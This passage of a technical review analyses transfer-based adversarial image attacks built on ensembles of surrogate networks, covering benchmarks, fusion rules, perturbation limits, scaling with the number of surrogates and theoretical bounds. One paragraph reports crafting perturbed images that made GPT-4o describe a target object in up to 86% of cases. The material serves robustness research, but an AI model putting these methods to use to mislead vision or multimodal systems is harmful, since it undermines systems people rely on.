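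How a surrogate was trained also matters. In the same benchmark, the images made with DIM that transferred best to an adversarially trained ResNet-50 came from an adversarially trained ConvNeXt, not from an ordinary ResNet-50. The team found that adversarially trained networks rely mostly on frequencies that ordinary networks ignore, so an attack on ordinary networks changes the wrong frequencies.

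*RobustBlack* (2024) tested 13 attacks against eight defences and similarly found that even the most advanced attacks had limited success against simple adversarially trained models. Success depended strongly on how well the surrogate's robustness matched the victim's. Changing the fusion rule cannot help an attack find a kind of weakness that none of the surrogates has.

A suitable surrogate can make a large difference. In the 2026 benchmark, the DRA attack fine-tunes ResNet-50 so that its gradients follow the distribution of real pictures more closely. Images made on that one network fooled the adversarially trained victim 70.8% of the time, compared with 43.4% for the plain ensemble of four.

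Evaluators have criticised narrow model choices for years. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-Based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li et al., 2023) warned that attacks were being compared unfairly and tested with too few surrogates and victims. *TransferBench*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, describes earlier evaluations of ensemble attacks that also query the victim as systematically biased, partly because those evaluations ignored how the choice of surrogates affects transfer.

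### Settings chosen for other surrogates

Benchmarks usually run each attack with its original settings, which favours attacks whose settings suit the new surrogates. *BlackboxBench* warns that AdaEA's two main settings, the strength of its weighting and the threshold of its filter, depend heavily on the surrogates. The default threshold, for instance, has no effect with five or more surrogates.

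The team used published settings where they existed and otherwise searched for values that worked with each surrogate and dataset. This is fairer than running an attack with settings that clearly fail, but it tunes some attacks more than others. A cleaner protocol would give every attack the same number of trial runs on a separate set of victims.

The perturbation limit can outweigh all of these choices. Liu and colleagues attacked GPT-4o with images made using 12 surrogate image encoders and counted how often its description of the image mentioned the target object. Averaged over five objects, success rose from 47% at a limit of 8/255 to 86% at 16/255. Scores from studies with different limits are therefore weak evidence of which attack is better.

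Smaller details can also change the results. Wang and colleagues point out that the torchvision library now provides more robust weights for its ResNets, so two papers that both name "ResNet-50" may have attacked different networks. They also advise saving adversarial images in an ordinary format before testing, because some studies test pixel values that such files can't store exactly.

### The gain from more surrogates

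Adding three surrogates to ResNet-50 raised MI-FGSM's success rate on the benchmark's transformers from 22.8% to 54.4%. The best newer fusion method, SMER, added 0.9 points. Both gains were measured with the same images, victim models and perturbation limit, so this is the most direct comparison between adding surrogates and changing the fusion method. The three added surrogates also come from different families, so the first gain reflects variety as well as number.

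Liu and colleagues measured their logarithmic trend with up to 64 randomly chosen surrogates, running 40 steps of CWA with SSA and aiming for one of five labels, such as "cat" or "ship", in 100 pictures. They fitted the formula

$$\text{success rate}=\alpha\log K+C$$

where $K$ is the number of surrogates, $\alpha$ depends on the victim and the target label, and $C$ also depends on the attack's settings. The formula can only hold over a limited range because success cannot exceed 100%. In untargeted attacks, the team had to lower the perturbation limit to 2/255 to see the trend before success levelled off.

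Larger ensembles of ordinary networks raised attack success by more than 70% against HGD, 30% against DiffPure and 20% against two adversarially trained models (apparently percentage points). If these gains are for going from one surrogate to 64, each of the six doublings added on average about 12, 5 and 3 points respectively (derived here). The two adversarially trained models use methods from 2016 and 2017, so the result does not show that adding surrogates is enough to defeat newer ones.

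Plain fusion also improved with more surrogates, but less than SVRE and CWA did. The team attributes the smaller improvement to conflict between the surrogates' gradients. It measured the averaged gradient and found that it shrank towards zero as more surrogates were added, which the team concludes makes the attack stall.

A shrinking average gradient is weak evidence that the individual gradients conflict. Thirty mutually perpendicular gradients of length 1 have an average of length $1/\sqrt{30}$, or 0.18, even though none opposes another. MI-FGSM also discards the length of the combined gradient, so shrinkage alone would not stop the attack (derived here).

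Saturation could also explain the result. The paper describes the MI-FGSM attack as working on the sum of the logits. If there are two labels and each of 30 surrogates favours the target label by a margin of 1, the summed margin is 30 and the gradient at the logits falls to about $10^{-13}$. Averaging the logits would leave it at 0.27 (derived here). Rerunning the test with averaged logits would show how much of plain fusion's disadvantage comes from summing the logits.

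### What the theory covers

The scaling study proves that when $K$ surrogates are drawn independently from one population, the distance between the picture found and the best picture shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$, and the excess loss in proportion to $1/K$. The proof assumes that the gradient is zero at both pictures, which may not be true when the limit on pixel changes stops the attack.

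For cross-entropy, the paper puts the excess loss at about $D/2K$, where $D$ is the number of colour values and $K$ is the number of surrogates. With 150,528 values and 64 surrogates, that is 1,176 (derived here), but the losses in the study are only about 0 to 10. The formula therefore cannot predict how much an attacker gains from additional surrogates, and only the experiments support the logarithmic trend.

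Yao and colleagues' bound (ICML 2025) leads to three recommendations: using more surrogates, making them more diverse, and using simpler ones if the attack overfits.

The bound's complexity term reflects how easily an attacker can exploit peculiarities of the particular surrogates. Suppose each surrogate is marked at random with a plus or a minus, and the attacker looks for a permitted picture with a high loss on the pluses and a low loss on the minuses. If such a picture usually exists, the term is large, and success on the surrogates is weaker evidence of success on other networks. For simple multi-layer networks, the limit on this term falls as $1/\sqrt N$, so going from four surrogates to 16 halves it. The limit is also lower when the networks' weights are smaller.

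Another term grows with the statistical dependence between the surrogates, so ten copies of one network do not count as ten independent draws. But independence does not guarantee variety, since independently trained networks can still make similar predictions.

The advice to use simpler surrogates is limited because the bound only covers victims from the same population as the surrogates. An attacker who switches to simple networks therefore gets a guarantee about simple victims, but not about a large transformer (derived here). Liu and colleagues also object that Yao and colleagues had to train networks from scratch to make them diverse enough for the theory.

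The bound says almost nothing about the fusion rule. Its factor of two holds for a picture that maximises the surrogates' average loss $L_E$, which is the objective of loss fusion. For a picture $x$ found in any other way, the same argument gives

$$L_P(x_{\text{best}})-L_P(x)\;\le\;2\sup_{x'}\big|L_P(x')-L_E(x')\big|+\Big(\max_{x'}L_E(x')-L_E(x)\Big)$$

where $L_P$ is the average loss over the population (derived here). The first term on the right is the same for every rule. The last one measures how far the attack falls short of the highest possible average loss on its surrogates.

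Loss fusion would make the last term zero if it reached the optimum, but ten sign steps rarely reach it. Another rule could come closer in the same ten steps, for example by keeping a saturated surrogate from losing its influence. Even then, the inequality would compare average losses, not success rates.
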